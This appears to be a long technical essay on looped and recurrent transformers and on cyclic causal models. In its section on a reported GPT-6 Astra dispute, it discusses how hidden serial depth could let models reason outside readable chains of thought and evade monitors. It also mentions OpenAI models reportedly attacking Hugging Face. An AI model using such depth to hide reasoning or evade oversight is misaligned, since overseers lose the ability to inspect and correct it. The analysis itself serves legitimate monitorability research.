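A long path is useful only if some influence survives the whole way along it. In older recurrent networks, a state had to pass through every intermediate position, and its influence tended to fade or explode. The Recurrent Transformer keeps the direct attention arrows as well. Oncescu and colleagues analyse a simplified layer that gives every position equal attention and has no feed-forward part. If each state is a single number, their result for the influence of the first input on output k is

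(a/k) × (1 + a/1)(1 + a/2) … (1 + a/(k−1)),

where a is the strength of the attention update. With a = 0.5 and k = 100, the influence is about 0.056. The direct arrow alone contributes 0.005, and the paths through intermediate positions contribute the rest. An old-style network that halved the influence at each position would leave about 10⁻³⁰. Real layers are more complicated, but the example shows how longer paths can add up without exploding.

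Switching off the feedback in these trained models shows that they rely on it. When Tirosh and colleagues replaced the fed-back states in the 1-billion-parameter LIFT with a constant vector, perplexity rose from 18.81 to 19.62, close to that of a standard transformer. Xiong and colleagues found that without feedback their smallest model was no better than an ordinary one.

These models may not use long chains of feedback. Each extra parallel pass over a text carries the feedback one position further, so the number of passes limits how many feedback arrows a chain can contain. Xiong and colleagues ran up to 32 passes on their smallest model. On ordinary text, nearly all the gain came from the second pass, which allows one feedback arrow, or a single return to the lower layers. Later passes lowered the loss by only about 0.0014 nats. The model had trained with only two passes and may never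 have learned to use longer chains, although training with a third pass improved the loss by only 0.0010 nats.

The shuffled cups require longer chains, and the training method made a large difference on this task. Tirosh and colleagues had found that standard two-layer transformers failed on lists of 12 instructions. They trained a LIFT of the same depth sequentially, so that feedback passed through every position, and it solved lists of every length it had trained on, up to 16 instructions. A second LIFT, trained in parallel on the first one's states, also solved 96% of lists of 32 instructions and 65% of lists of 64.

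A third LIFT learned from a standard transformer that solved only 3% of the 12-instruction lists. The LIFT solved all of them and about half of the 16-instruction lists, but failed on anything longer. Its architecture allowed the same long paths as the second LIFT's.

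## Running the same layers repeatedly

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times to each token before predicting the next one. Its recurrence therefore runs through the depth of the network instead of along the text, as it does in designs such as Turbo Connection, which send a hidden state on to the next token. Mozer and colleagues use this distinction to classify recurrent transformers.

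### From the opening layers to the prediction

In 2025, Geiping and colleagues introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it uses repeatedly, and two closing layers. Suppose the input is "Fido is a". The opening layers turn the three token vectors into three hidden states, which together we can call e. The program also fills a starting state z(0) of the same size with random numbers. It joins z(0) to e, multiplies the pair by a learned matrix to bring it back to normal size, and runs the result through the four shared layers to get z(1). Then it joins z(1) to the same e and runs the same four layers again. After r loops, the closing layers turn z(r) into probabilities for the next token. If f stands for one trip through the block, each loop follows the rule

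z(r) = f(z(r−1), e).

Supplying e again in every loop is called input injection. Ouro, another looped model from 2025, has no opening layers and no injection. It passes the token vectors through its whole stack four times, so the text enters only at the start.

Huginn is trained with a random number of loops, averaging 32, so that it works at many depths. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) trains models in a similar way, with average depths of 4, 8 and 32.

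Developers can also convert an existing model. Each layer of a transformer adds its update to the same residual stream, so the output of a middle layer is in a form that earlier layers can use. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) relies on this to feed a block's output back into the block, then continues training so the model learns to benefit from the repetition.

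Looping reduces the memory needed to store weights, but not the amount of computation. Running four layers 32 times takes about as much computation as running 128 different layers once, but requires storing only four layers' weights.

### The same loop, unrolled

In *The Specter Of Neuralese* (2026), a small example has four layers, and layers 2 and 3 run three times. The order is

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4,

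which makes eight steps. The number 2 appears three times in this list, but each appearance is a separate computation that produces new hidden states. If we number the steps from 1 to 8, every arrow leads from a lower number to a higher one, and the proof for a single forward pass applies without any change. A looped transformer is an ordinary deep transformer in which some layers happen to have identical weights. With 32 loops, Huginn has 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in this sense.

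In a diagram with one box for each set of weights, an arrow leads from layer 3 back to layer 2, forming a cycle. The cycle appears because the diagram is a collapsed graph, which merges the hidden states from three loops into one point.

### When a cyclic equation becomes available

A single number can show what happens when a loop settles. Let the rule be z(r) = 0.5 z(r−1) + e, with e = 4 and z(0) = 0. The states are then 0, 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and so on towards 8. At 8 another loop changes nothing, because 0.5 × 8 + 4 = 8. This is a fixed point, and it satisfies

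z* = f(z*, e).

Here z* appears on both sides, so a causal model with this equation would be cyclic, with an arrow from z* to itself. The equation correctly describes where the state ends up but leaves out the individual loops. It is false at loop 3, where the state is 7 and the next state is 7.5.

The equation can also have a solution that the loop never reaches. If we replace 0.5 with 2, then −4 is a fixed point, since 2 × (−4) + 4 = −4. But a run that starts at 0 goes to 4, 12 and 28, moving further from −4 each time. A cyclic description is therefore useful only for a model whose states settle.

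When they do settle, the starting point and small disturbances stop mattering. If the state in the first example is set to 20, the next values are 14, 11 and 9.5, and the state returns to 8. For the same reason, without injection, the rule would have no e and the state would shrink to 0 whatever the text was. With injection, the state it settles to still depends on the text but not on the starting point.

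The idea of using the fixed point itself comes from deep equilibrium models, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2019. These models define their output as the solution of the cyclic equation. A program can look for the solution with any numerical method and calculate the training gradients from the solution alone, without going back through the steps that led to it. Huginn and Ouro instead define their output as the result of a certain number of loops, which may or may not reach a fixed point.

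### What the hidden states do

In Huginn, Geiping and colleagues saw some hidden states settle, some orbit and some drift steadily in one direction. Park and Rusch (2026), summarizing this and later work in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, report that the orbits and drifts appear particularly on tokens that need more computation.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares Huginn, a 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, a converted Llama model and the 770-million-parameter Parcae on 256 school maths problems from GSM8K. It measures how far each state is from its value after 128 loops. This distance shrank quickly in three of the models, while Ouro kept drifting. Because the distance must reach zero at loop 128 in any model, the evidence that a model settles is how early the distance drops. In the models that settled,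 some tokens' states orbited or drifted, but the vast majority reached a fixed point.

Tokens don't all settle after the same number of loops. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, counted a token in Huginn as settled once its state changed by less than 2% in every further loop. Later tokens sometimes settled before the earlier tokens they read from, and the correlation between position and settling time was only 0.14.

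Blayney and colleagues describe the settled models as following "constant cyclic trajectories". For example, suppose one layer adds 3 to its input and a second halves the result. Starting from 10, the values are 13, 6.5, 9.5, 4.75, 7.75, 3.875 and so on, until they alternate between 6 after the first layer and 3 after the second. Blayney and colleagues prove more generally that if a block of layers reaches a fixed point, the state after each layer also reaches one, and these fixed points can all be different.

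A cyclic trajectory is a repeating sequence of states, not a variable that causes itself. Each 6 comes from the 3 before it and leads to the 3 after it. The repeated values are equal, but they belong to different loops, so they are different variables in the unrolled graph. An orbit in Huginn is different because the state keeps changing even when we look at it only once per loop.

Attention settles as the hidden states do. Blayney and colleagues prove that the change in a layer's attention pattern from one loop to the next is at most a constant times the change in the hidden states. Over eight loops, each layer's attention pattern was most similar to its own patterns in the other loops. This was true even of Ouro, though not when it ran for more loops.

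Standard transformers tend to work in stages, where some layers mix a lot of information between tokens and layers near the top refine the prediction. To measure mixing, Blayney and colleagues calculated how evenly each attention head spreads its weights, on a scale from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (equal on all). In the looped models, mixing rose and fell in the same pattern in every loop. The pattern in each of Ouro's loops resembled the one across the full depth of a standard Llama model, although Ouro was trained with loops from the start. In the converted models, the opening and closing layers kept the first and last stages, and the loop repeated the middle ones. Huginn's pattern didn't match any standard model the researchers knew of.

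So the eight loops go through similar stages repeatedly, each time on a state that earlier loops have already worked on, rather than spreading the stages from first loop to last as one very deep standard model would across its layers. *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (2025) reports a result consistent with this in a 12-layer model with three looped parts, where repeating a part made fine adjustments and moving between parts made larger, slower changes.

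That paper also proposes stopping the loop once two successive updates are nearly the same, which gave a better balance of speed and quality than stopping when updates became small. Stopping under this rule doesn't show that the model has reached a fixed point, because a state that keeps changing by the same amount in the same direction also has identical updates.

Whether a model settles depends largely on its design. Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer models with random weights. None of the designs was stable without input injection. Most became stable when it was added, but Ouro's method of rescaling hidden states still made the model unstable. One design without injection looked stable when they compared only the directions of its states, because the states grew without limit and each update was too small relative to them to change their direction much.

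Part of the explanation is the number 0.5 in the toy example. For some designs, the loop's rule splits into

z(r) = A z(r−1) + B e + a nonlinear remainder,

where A and B are matrices. If we ignore the remainder, the loop settles only if the spectral radius of A (the size of its largest eigenvalue, which plays the part of the 0.5) is below 1. Without injection A leaves the state as it is, so its spectral radius is exactly 1. In three trained, converted models it was between 0.45 and 0.52. Huginn's was 0.24, though the split doesn't strictly apply to Huginn because it also rescales its states. The remainder contains most of what the layers compute, so this can only be a partial account.

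### Oscillation on the way to an answer

Park and Rusch studied what happens when a state swings around its fixed point. They used two small puzzle-solving networks, FPRM and HRM, rather than language models. Near the fixed point, the distance from it, d(r), follows roughly

d(r+1) = J d(r),

where J is a matrix. In FPRM, one part of this distance changed sign at every loop. In HRM, one part moved in a spiral.

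If each loop multiplies the size of one part of the state by q, that part takes about log 100 / (−log q) loops to shrink to 1% of its original size. That is 7 loops for q = 0.5 and 44 for q = 0.9. Park and Rusch prove that a slowly shrinking oscillation also delays the rest of the state, because the oscillation keeps disturbing it. If the oscillation has q = 0.9, the whole state takes about 44 loops to settle, even if everything else could settle in 7 on its own. If q = 1, the state never settles.

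To test this, they left the oscillating part alone, halved it or removed it at one loop near the fixed point, then let the network run as usual. The effects on the rest of the state closely matched the calculation, and removing the oscillation made the network settle sooner without changing its answer.

Oscillation can still be useful. When Park and Rusch suppressed it continuously in FPRM, starting before the answer was stable, performance fell. Nobody has shown that the orbits in Huginn work the same way. Huginn predicts text, so it has no single answer to approach as a Sudoku solver does.

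Park and Rusch's architecture lets each token's state rotate in certain directions without affecting the result. The raw state can keep rotating for as long as the network runs, while everything that affects the answer stays constant. So whether such a network has reached a fixed point depends on which variables we include.

### Training a model to settle

Every loop normally stores its own keys and values for each token, so the cache grows with the number of loops. If the states have settled, the program can keep only the last loop's keys and values, and every loop at later tokens can read those. With five loops, this reduced the cache in Huang and colleagues' models from 12 sets of keys and values to 4.

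Sharing the cache works badly if the states haven't settled. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model that always used the same number of loops. It scored 50.6% on GSM8K with the full cache and 21.2% with the shared cache. Other models of the same size, which learned during training how often to use each number of loops, stayed within 0.4 points of their full-cache results on average over several tests, though their drop on GSM8K alone could be larger. The contrast is still big, and agrees with earlier findings that sharing hardly affects Huginn on GSM8K but ruins Ouro.

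A model that always runs five loops can use each loop for a different computation, so the first loop at a new token may need what the first loop stored at earlier tokens. Training with a random number of loops makes this specialization harder to learn. It also uses some of the training on depths that nobody will need, so Huang and colleagues let the model shift its training towards depths where it predicts well, but penalize it for concentrating on too few.

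Sending gradients back through only the last two loops, which takes less compute, also had a large effect. Training normally sends them back through all the loops. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods in models that always trained with five loops.

| Change after training | Increase in perplexity, gradients through all loops | Increase, gradients through the last two |
|---|---|---|
| 64 loops instead of 5 | over 25% | at most 2% |
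| Shared cache | 21% | at most 3% |

Huang and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the settled state without running the loops. It processed long prompts up to 1.79 times as fast as the looped model and scored 1.0 to 4.5 points lower on average. This supports the fixed-point equation as a description of these models, because a different computation arrived near the same state. But the match is only approximate, and some researchers prefer a small, fixed number of loops in which the state doesn't settle.

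### Depth that accumulates from token to token

Sharing the cache also changes the causal graph. With a full cache, loop 3 at "dog" reads what loop 3 stored at "a", and the longest path stays the same length however long the text is, as in a standard transformer. With a shared cache, loop 1 at "dog" reads what the last loop stored at "a", so the loops at "dog" can build on that result before passing it on.

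Suppose the block has k layers and runs r times, and the whole unrolled stack has L layers. The longest path through n tokens then has

L + (n − 1)(r − 1)k

layer steps. For Huginn with 32 loops and a shared cache, that would be 124,008 steps over 1,000 tokens, compared with 132 for a full cache. The graph remains acyclic, since the new arrows all lead to later positions.

Geiping and colleagues described a milder version in their paper on Huginn. The cache has a limited number of slots, and later loops overwrite what earlier loops stored. With 10 loops and 5 slots, loop 6 replaces what loop 1 stored, so loop 1 at the next token reads what loop 6 stored. They noted that this makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

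The depth builds up across tokens only when the model processes them one after another. It usually processes a prompt in parallel, so no token's last loop is finished when the next token's first loop starts. During generation, each token's last loop can pass results to the next token's first loop, whatever tokens the model writes. The model could write only a row of dots and its opaque serial depth would still grow with the length of the text, as in the designs that feed a hidden state forward.

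There is little evidence so far that models use these paths. In Huang and colleagues' models with sampled depths, sharing the cache changed perplexity by less than 1%, which suggests that the models make much the same predictions with or without the long paths. These models were also trained in parallel, where the paths don't exist. But an average over ordinary text could hide an effect on the few problems that need many sequential steps, and reinforcement learning on text generated with a shared cache might train a model to use the paths.

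### Recirculation in a frozen model

Recirculation, another 2026 proposal by Mozer and colleagues, adds feedback to a finished model without changing any weights. The program runs the model once and saves the hidden state at a deep layer s. It then runs the model again and mixes that state into a shallower layer d:

new h(t, d) = β h(t, d) + α h(t, s) × |h(t, d)| / |h(t, s)|.

The fraction scales the deep state to the length of the shallow one, and α and β set the proportions. For Gemma 3 1B, the best settings were feeding layer 11 into layer 4 with α = 0.25 and β = 0.9. The graph has no cycle, even though h(t, s) depends on h(t, d) in the formula. The deep state comes from the first run and changes the second, and the two runs have separate variables.

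In *Write Back the Δ*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect using about 33,000 tokens of web text per model. They also tried writing back the shallow layer's own state, and the difference between the deep and shallow states.

| Model | Deep state | Shallow layer's own state | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | −3.5% | +1.1% | −5.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.8% | +0.9% | −7.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −3.5% | +1.1% | −6.4% |
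| Qwen3 4B | −3.7% | +0.1% | −6.0% |

The percentages are changes in perplexity, so negative numbers are improvements. The third column is a control in which adding a state that contains nothing new made predictions slightly worse, so the gain must come from what the deeper layers computed.

Across eight reasoning tests, recirculation raised the average accuracy of three models by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, while generation took nearly twice as long. Simply repeating some middle layers of the frozen models raised accuracy by 0.5 to 0.6 points but left perplexity almost unchanged.

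Ye and colleagues are promoting a rival method, which writes back the differences and learns which layers to connect. It gained 2.1 to 2.3 points, or 1.8 to 2.1 when it sent the differences to the next token instead of running the model twice. In their tests across ten collections of text, recirculation reduced Gemma 3 12B's perplexity by 24%, compared with 7% to 11% for the other models. But Gemma 3 12B oddly started at 32.8, far worse than the smaller Gemma 3 4B at 17.2, so some of its gain may come from correcting a fault in the set-up.

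### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The technology publication The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra was a looped transformer the week OpenAI released the model in September 2026. According to the blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), the report compared OpenAI's approach to Huginn and said that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

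Pachocki publicly replied to this reporting by calling it confused and saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. His reply neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops its layers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...*, treats the looping as a fact and reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited how far it used the looped architecture. If this paraphrase is exact, it amounts to a confirmation, but Kahn doesn't quote any of them saying so.

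The only evidence for looping is still a press report, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim of a factor of two. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains the claim using made-up figures of 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra. The figure of three or four loops for Astra in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* is also a guess.

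If Pachocki's claim is right, looping by itself should make little difference to how much a model can work out between written tokens. A model that runs its 32 layers twice is as deep as a 64-layer model, and nobody objected when developers built deeper models. The looped model also still writes a chain of thought. Kahn describes a looped model whose final answer is the only text a person can read, but that description would fit a model that did all of its reasoning inside the loop.

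Several critics worried more about what comes next. Before Pachocki's reply, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, told Pachocki in response that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked him to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

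The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a more technical objection, that OpenAI may have set the number of loops low for now and could easily raise it. A model that always trained with the same few loops tends to get worse when it runs many more, as Huang and colleagues' 25% increase in perplexity shows. A model that has learned to settle can run for longer without this problem, but further loops change almost nothing once its state has settled. Adding loops would matter most for problems on which a stable model is still making progress when the loops run out. Greenblatt also asked about further training, which could increase the number of loops a model can usefully run.

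It is also unclear how much depth is too much. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without writing out its reasoning. By that estimate, doubling the depth would allow tasks about six times as long. However, the estimate comes from experiments that used open models and had several confounding factors, and loops probably help less than new layers because they add no new weights. The post also cites Joey Yudelson's rough calculation that a model would need 6 to 8 times as many layers to become twice as good at evading monitors, which makes doubling the depth look less serious.

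Fabien Roger has proposed a far looser limit, under which a model still reasons mainly in text if it never does more than 100,000 serial operations between readable tokens. He counts about 400 operations for one pass of GPT-3, so the limit would allow 250 loops. Sheffield and colleagues' formula counts smaller operations and gives the same pass a depth of about 8,000, so the same limit would allow only 12 loops. Geoffrey Irving asked experts on circuit complexity about such arguments and reports their view that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low.

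Pachocki's statement also leaves out how Astra stores its keys and values. If Astra shares them between loops, a limit on the depth for each token wouldn't limit the depth over a whole text. There is no public evidence that Astra does this, and OpenAI could settle the matter with one sentence about the model's cache.

On the day of the release, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than it would like. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company found this in evaluations of whether the model could evade oversight, and it called the decline in monitorability serious. It added that Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. Pachocki had already said that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. He told reporters that OpenAI might train its models to write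 more in their chains of thought, or monitor their internal activations as well.

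## Causal models that allow cycles

In an acyclic causal model, we can compute the variables one at a time, each after its direct causes. If X depends on Y and Y depends on X, we can't compute either one first, so we have to look for values that satisfy both equations together. A solution gives every variable a value that satisfies its equation. Once the exogenous values are given, an acyclic model has exactly one solution, while a cyclic model can have none, one or several.

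Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a digit X and a variable Y that is either true or false.

| Equation for X | Equation for Y | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true if X exceeds 5 | X = 0 with Y false |
| 6 if Y is true, otherwise 0 | true if X exceeds 5 | X = 6 with Y true; X = 0 with Y false |
| 6 if Y is true, otherwise 0 | true if X is at most 5 | none |

The model in the first row is acyclic. In the second row, X and Y support each other, so two states are consistent, and the equations don't determine which one the system is in. In the third row, if Y is true, X equals 6, which makes Y false. X then equals 0, which makes Y true again. A process that followed these equations step by step would keep cycling, much as a thermostat does.

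Setting Y to true in the third row replaces its equation, which removes the conflict and leaves one solution, with X = 6.

### A linear loop

Cyclic models can also have exactly one solution. Take

X = aY + U
Y = bX + V,

where U and V are exogenous. Substituting the second equation into the first gives X = abX + aV + U, so

X = (U + aV)/(1 − ab) and Y = (V + bU)/(1 − ab),

unless ab = 1. With a = 0.5, b = 0.8, U = 1 and V = 0, X is about 1.67 and Y about 1.33.

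The product ab is the loop's gain, the fraction of a change in X that comes back to X after one trip around the loop. Here it is 0.4. U contributes 1 to X directly, 0.4 after one trip, 0.16 after two, and so on, for a total of about 1.67.

Setting Y to 0 makes X equal to U, which is 1. Setting Y to 1.33, the value it already had, doesn't change X, but it still cuts the loop, so raising U by 1 now raises X by 1 instead of 1.67.

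With a = 2, b = 1 and the same U and V, the formulas give X = Y = −1, which satisfy both equations. But repeatedly updating X and then Y from 0 takes both to 1, 3, 7 and 15, away from the solution, as in the looped example with 2 in place of 0.5. Raising U from 1 to 2 also moves the solution in the wrong direction, from −1 to −2, even though every coefficient is positive and a higher U would make the actual process rise faster.

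Whether a process reaches the solution can also depend on how it updates. With a = −2 and b = 1, the solution is X = Y = 1/3. Starting from 0, full updates give 1, −1, 3, −5, and the swings keep growing. If X and Y move only a quarter of the way towards the values their equations give at each step, they spiral in to 1/3.

When ab = 1, the loop returns every change in full. If a = b = 1, for example, the equations have no solution unless U + V = 0, in which case they have infinitely many.

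### What unique solutions guarantee

*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) develops a general theory of causal models that allow cycles and have random exogenous variables. Its main condition is unique solvability. A model is uniquely solvable for a group of its variables if the group's equations have exactly one solution for every setting of the other variables and almost every setting of the exogenous ones, where any exceptions have total probability zero. If this holds for all the variables together, the model has a solution, and all its solutions have the same probability distribution.

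An intervention can destroy this property. Here is a simplified version of one of their examples:

P = Q + R + U
Q = −R
R = P

Q and R cancel, so P = U. P is in two loops, one through R with gain 1 and one through Q with gain −1. Setting Q to 1 cuts the loop through Q and leaves P = 1 + P + U, which has no solution unless U is −1. Fixing the value of R as well makes the model solvable again.

Bongers and colleagues prove that an intervention has a unique result if the model is uniquely solvable for the variables that the intervention does not set. They call a model "simple" if it is uniquely solvable for every group of variables. Every intervention on a simple model therefore has a unique result, and simple models keep most of the convenient properties of acyclic ones.

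The linear loop is simple whenever ab differs from 1, including when a = 2 and b = 1. So a model can meet even this strict condition while the process behind it diverges from the solution. The theorems are about the equations and don't show that the process ever reaches the solution.

The condition is also easy to misjudge. Bongers and colleagues offer this model as one that is uniquely solvable for every group:

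X₁ = E₁
X₂ = E₂
X₃ = X₁X₄ + E₃
X₄ = X₂X₃ + E₄

The four E's are independent and normally distributed. If X₁ and X₂ are set to 1, the remaining equations are X₃ = X₄ + E₃ and X₄ = X₃ + E₄, which have no solution unless E₃ + E₄ = 0. The gain of the loop between X₃ and X₄ is X₁X₂. Without intervention, the gain equals 1 with probability zero, but an intervention can set it to 1, and the definition requires a solution for every value of X₁ and X₂.

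### Hidden variables and missing arrows

Researchers often want to leave variables out of a model, which is called marginalization. In the first linear example, Y can be left out by substituting its equation into the one for X. This gives X = 0.4X + 1, and X is still 1.67. Bongers and colleagues prove that if a model is uniquely solvable for the omitted variables, the smaller model gives the same results as the original for observations, interventions on the remaining variables, and counterfactuals (what would have happened in the same case under a different intervention).

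Without that condition, a smaller model may not exist. Suppose A = A + B + C, B = B and C = 0. The first equation holds only if B + C = 0, so setting both B and C to 1 leaves the model without a solution. That same intervention fixes every value in a model containing only B and C, so any such model would still have a solution and could not reproduce the original.

In the equation X = 0.4X + 1, X is its own cause by Geiger and colleagues' test, because changing X on the right changes the value the equation gives. Bongers and colleagues draw no arrow from X to itself, because the equation has the same solution as X = 5/3, which has no X on the right. They draw such an arrow only when an equation doesn't determine a single value, as with X = X. The two definitions also give different results for z* = 0.5z* + e, the fixed-point equation in the toy version of a looped transformer, because that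 equation is equivalent to z* = 2e.

Arrows can mislead in a more serious way. In an acyclic model, setting one variable can affect another only if a directed path connects them. Bongers and colleagues give a cyclic model in which this fails:

A = E
B = 1 if A = C, otherwise B + 1
C = C
D = C

B's equation has no solution unless A = C, so D always equals A. Setting A to 5 therefore makes D equal 5, even though A has an arrow only to B, and B has no arrow to C or D. This happens because C's own equation allows any number, but all the equations hold together only if C equals A. Nobody is likely to write such a model for a real system. The graph regains its usual causal meaning if the model is also uniquely solvable for every smaller group of variables that contains all of its own causes. Here C alone is such a group, but its equation doesn't have a unique solution.

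### What replaces d-separation

Researchers use the graph of an acyclic model to work out which variables are independent. The standard rule is d-separation, which checks whether a set of observed variables blocks every path between two others. An observed variable blocks a path if it is in the middle of a chain, as B is in A → B → C. In A → B ← C, where two arrows meet, B blocks the path unless B or something it causes is observed.

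This rule can fail when there are cycles. In the model with X₁ to X₄, the arrows are X₁ → X₃, X₂ → X₄, and one in each direction between X₃ and X₄. By d-separation, someone who has observed X₃ and X₄ learns nothing about X₂ from being told X₁, because each path has an observed variable in the middle of a chain. But solving the loop puts a factor of

|1 − X₁X₂|

into the joint probability density of the four variables. When X₁X₂ is close to 1, the loop amplifies the noise so much that moderate values of X₃ and X₄ become rare. If we observe moderate values and then learn that X₁ = 1, X₂ is unlikely to be near 1. If we learn instead that X₁ = −1, X₂ is unlikely to be near −1. X₁ and X₂ are therefore dependent.

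The replacement is σ-separation, which Forré and Mooij developed from earlier work by Spirtes. Under this rule, an observed variable blocks a chain only if its outgoing arrow in the chain leaves the loop it belongs to. On the path X₁ → X₃ → X₄ ← X₂, X₃ no longer blocks the path, because X₄ is in the same loop. The new rule therefore does not imply that X₁ and X₂ are independent.

σ-separation is safer but finds fewer independencies. Simple models obey it, and Bongers and colleagues note that d-separation still works for simple models that are linear or have only discrete variables. In a linear loop, the corresponding factor is |1 − ab|, a constant, which can't create a dependence.

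### How a cycle arises from an acyclic process

Geiger and colleagues use bubble sort to show how a cycle can arise from a process that has none. The algorithm passes through a list from left to right, swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, and repeats until nothing changes.

| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After pass 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| After pass 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
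| After pass 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The detailed model has variables for every comparison and for every place after every pass. Hiding the comparisons leaves one variable for each cell of the table. Each place except the last then receives the smaller of the next item in the old list and the largest item in that list up to and including its own place. The last place receives the largest item. (Geiger and colleagues' printed formula is slightly different. For the input 3, 1, 2, it puts a 1 in the second place, where the algorithm puts a 2.) Every arrow leads from one pass to the next, so the graph is acyclic.

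The next step merges all the passes for each place into one variable. The variable for place 1 is the whole sequence 2, 1, 1, …, and the variable for place 2 is 1, 2, 2, …. Place 1 after pass 2 depends on place 2 after pass 1, and place 2 after pass 2 depends on place 1 after pass 1, so the merged variables have arrows in both directions and form a cycle. Merging loses no information, and the model still has exactly one solution for each input, because going round the cycle always leads to a later pass and so no single value depends on itself.

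The last step keeps only the value at which each sequence settles, here 1, 2 and 3. Geiger and colleagues describe the resulting model in two ways that don't quite match. They say its equations map the unsorted input to the sorted list, which requires no cycle, since place 1 is the smallest input. They also call it a cyclic model that any sorted list solves, which fits equations that require only that another pass would change nothing. Both 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 satisfy such equations, even if the input was 3, 2, 1.

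To decide whether a coarse model is faithful to a detailed one, Geiger and colleagues build on a test that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017. The test needs a map τ from detailed states to coarse states and a map ω from detailed interventions to coarse ones. If M is the detailed model and M* the coarse one, every intervention i that has a translation must satisfy

τ(solutions of M after i) = solutions of M* after ω(i).

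Intervening on a model and simplifying it must give the same result in either order. A coarse model can meet this requirement for some interventions while others have no equivalent in it.

### Systems that come to rest

Physical systems can lead to cyclic models in a similar way. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) starts from differential equations, which give the rate at which each variable changes. These rates are all zero at equilibrium, and setting them to zero produces one equation per variable that does not involve time.

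One of their examples is a row of masses joined by springs, with friction. Suppose two masses sit between walls at positions 0 and 3, joined by three identical springs. Each mass comes to rest halfway between its neighbours, so

Q₁ = Q₂/2
Q₂ = (Q₁ + 3)/2,

and the masses rest at 1 and 2. The model is cyclic because each mass affects where the other comes to rest. Holding the second mass at 1.5 moves the first to 0.75.

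We also have to track which equation belongs to which variable. Once the rates are zero, the two equations are purely algebraic, and nothing in them shows which one an intervention on Q₂ should replace. Mooij and colleagues therefore label each equation with the variable whose rate it came from. They prove that if the system settles to the same equilibrium from every starting point, with and without the relevant interventions, then intervening on the differential equations gives the same answer as intervening on the equilibrium model.

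The equilibrium model doesn't show how fast the system settles. Thicker oil around the masses would change how long they wobble but not where they stop. Many different processes therefore lead to the same causal model. Mooij and colleagues recommend using the differential equations when measurements over time are available, and the equilibrium model when they are not.

Their theorem doesn't cover systems that keep changing. In a standard model of predators and prey, the numbers of wolves and rabbits rise and fall forever. Suppose the number of rabbits, R, changes at the rate R × (2 − 0.1W), where W is the number of wolves. The rabbits die out if we hold W at 30, multiply without limit if we hold it at 10, and stay at their starting number if we hold it at 20. But for W = 10, the equilibrium equation 0 = R × (2 − 0.1W) has only the solution R = 0, which wrongly suggests extinction. Mooij and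 colleagues make this mistake when they say that the rabbits die out for every number of wolves except the one that keeps the rabbit population constant.

### Holding a variable or changing it once

In Mooij and colleagues' theorem, an intervention holds a variable at a constant value permanently from the start. A controller could do this by pushing the variable back whenever it strayed, and Mooij and colleagues model a perfect intervention as the limit of an infinitely strong controller. In *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018) point out that an intervention could also prescribe a variable's whole course over time, or fix its value at only one moment.

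A model with an unrolled graph can represent all of these. After we merge the time copies, holding a variable fixed throughout usually still has a counterpart in the merged model, because it replaces the equations of all the copies in the same way, but changing only one copy may not have a counterpart.

In the first linear example, holding Y at 0 keeps X at 1. If we set Y to 0 only once, repeated updating takes X through 1, 1.4 and 1.56 and back to 1.67. In the equilibrium model, this brief change looks the same as doing nothing.

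A brief change can also have a permanent effect. In Geiger and colleagues' model with two solutions, suppose X is 0 and Y is false. If we briefly set Y to true and X updates before Y does, X becomes 6, which keeps Y true after we stop setting it. The merged model allows both states but cannot represent the temporary change that moved the system from one to the other.

With bubble sort, the timing of the intervention matters as well. If we set place 1 to 5 after the first pass, the list becomes 5, 1, 3 and ends up as 1, 3, 5. If we do it after the second pass, the list becomes 5, 2, 3 and ends up as 2, 3, 5. A model of the final values has one variable for place 1, and setting it to 5 matches neither case, since place 1 doesn't end at 5 in either. The model that keeps whole sequences doesn't solve the problem, because an ordinary intervention on it must prescribe the entire sequence for place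 1, which would stop place 1 from responding to the other places in later passes.

### Equilibria that depend on the starting point

A structural causal model may be unable to describe where a system settles, even if we only intervene by holding variables constant. Blom and colleagues prove this for a common chemical reaction. An enzyme E binds to a substrate S to form a complex C, which either splits back into enzyme and substrate or turns into a product P and releases the enzyme. Substrate flows in at a constant rate and product flows out.

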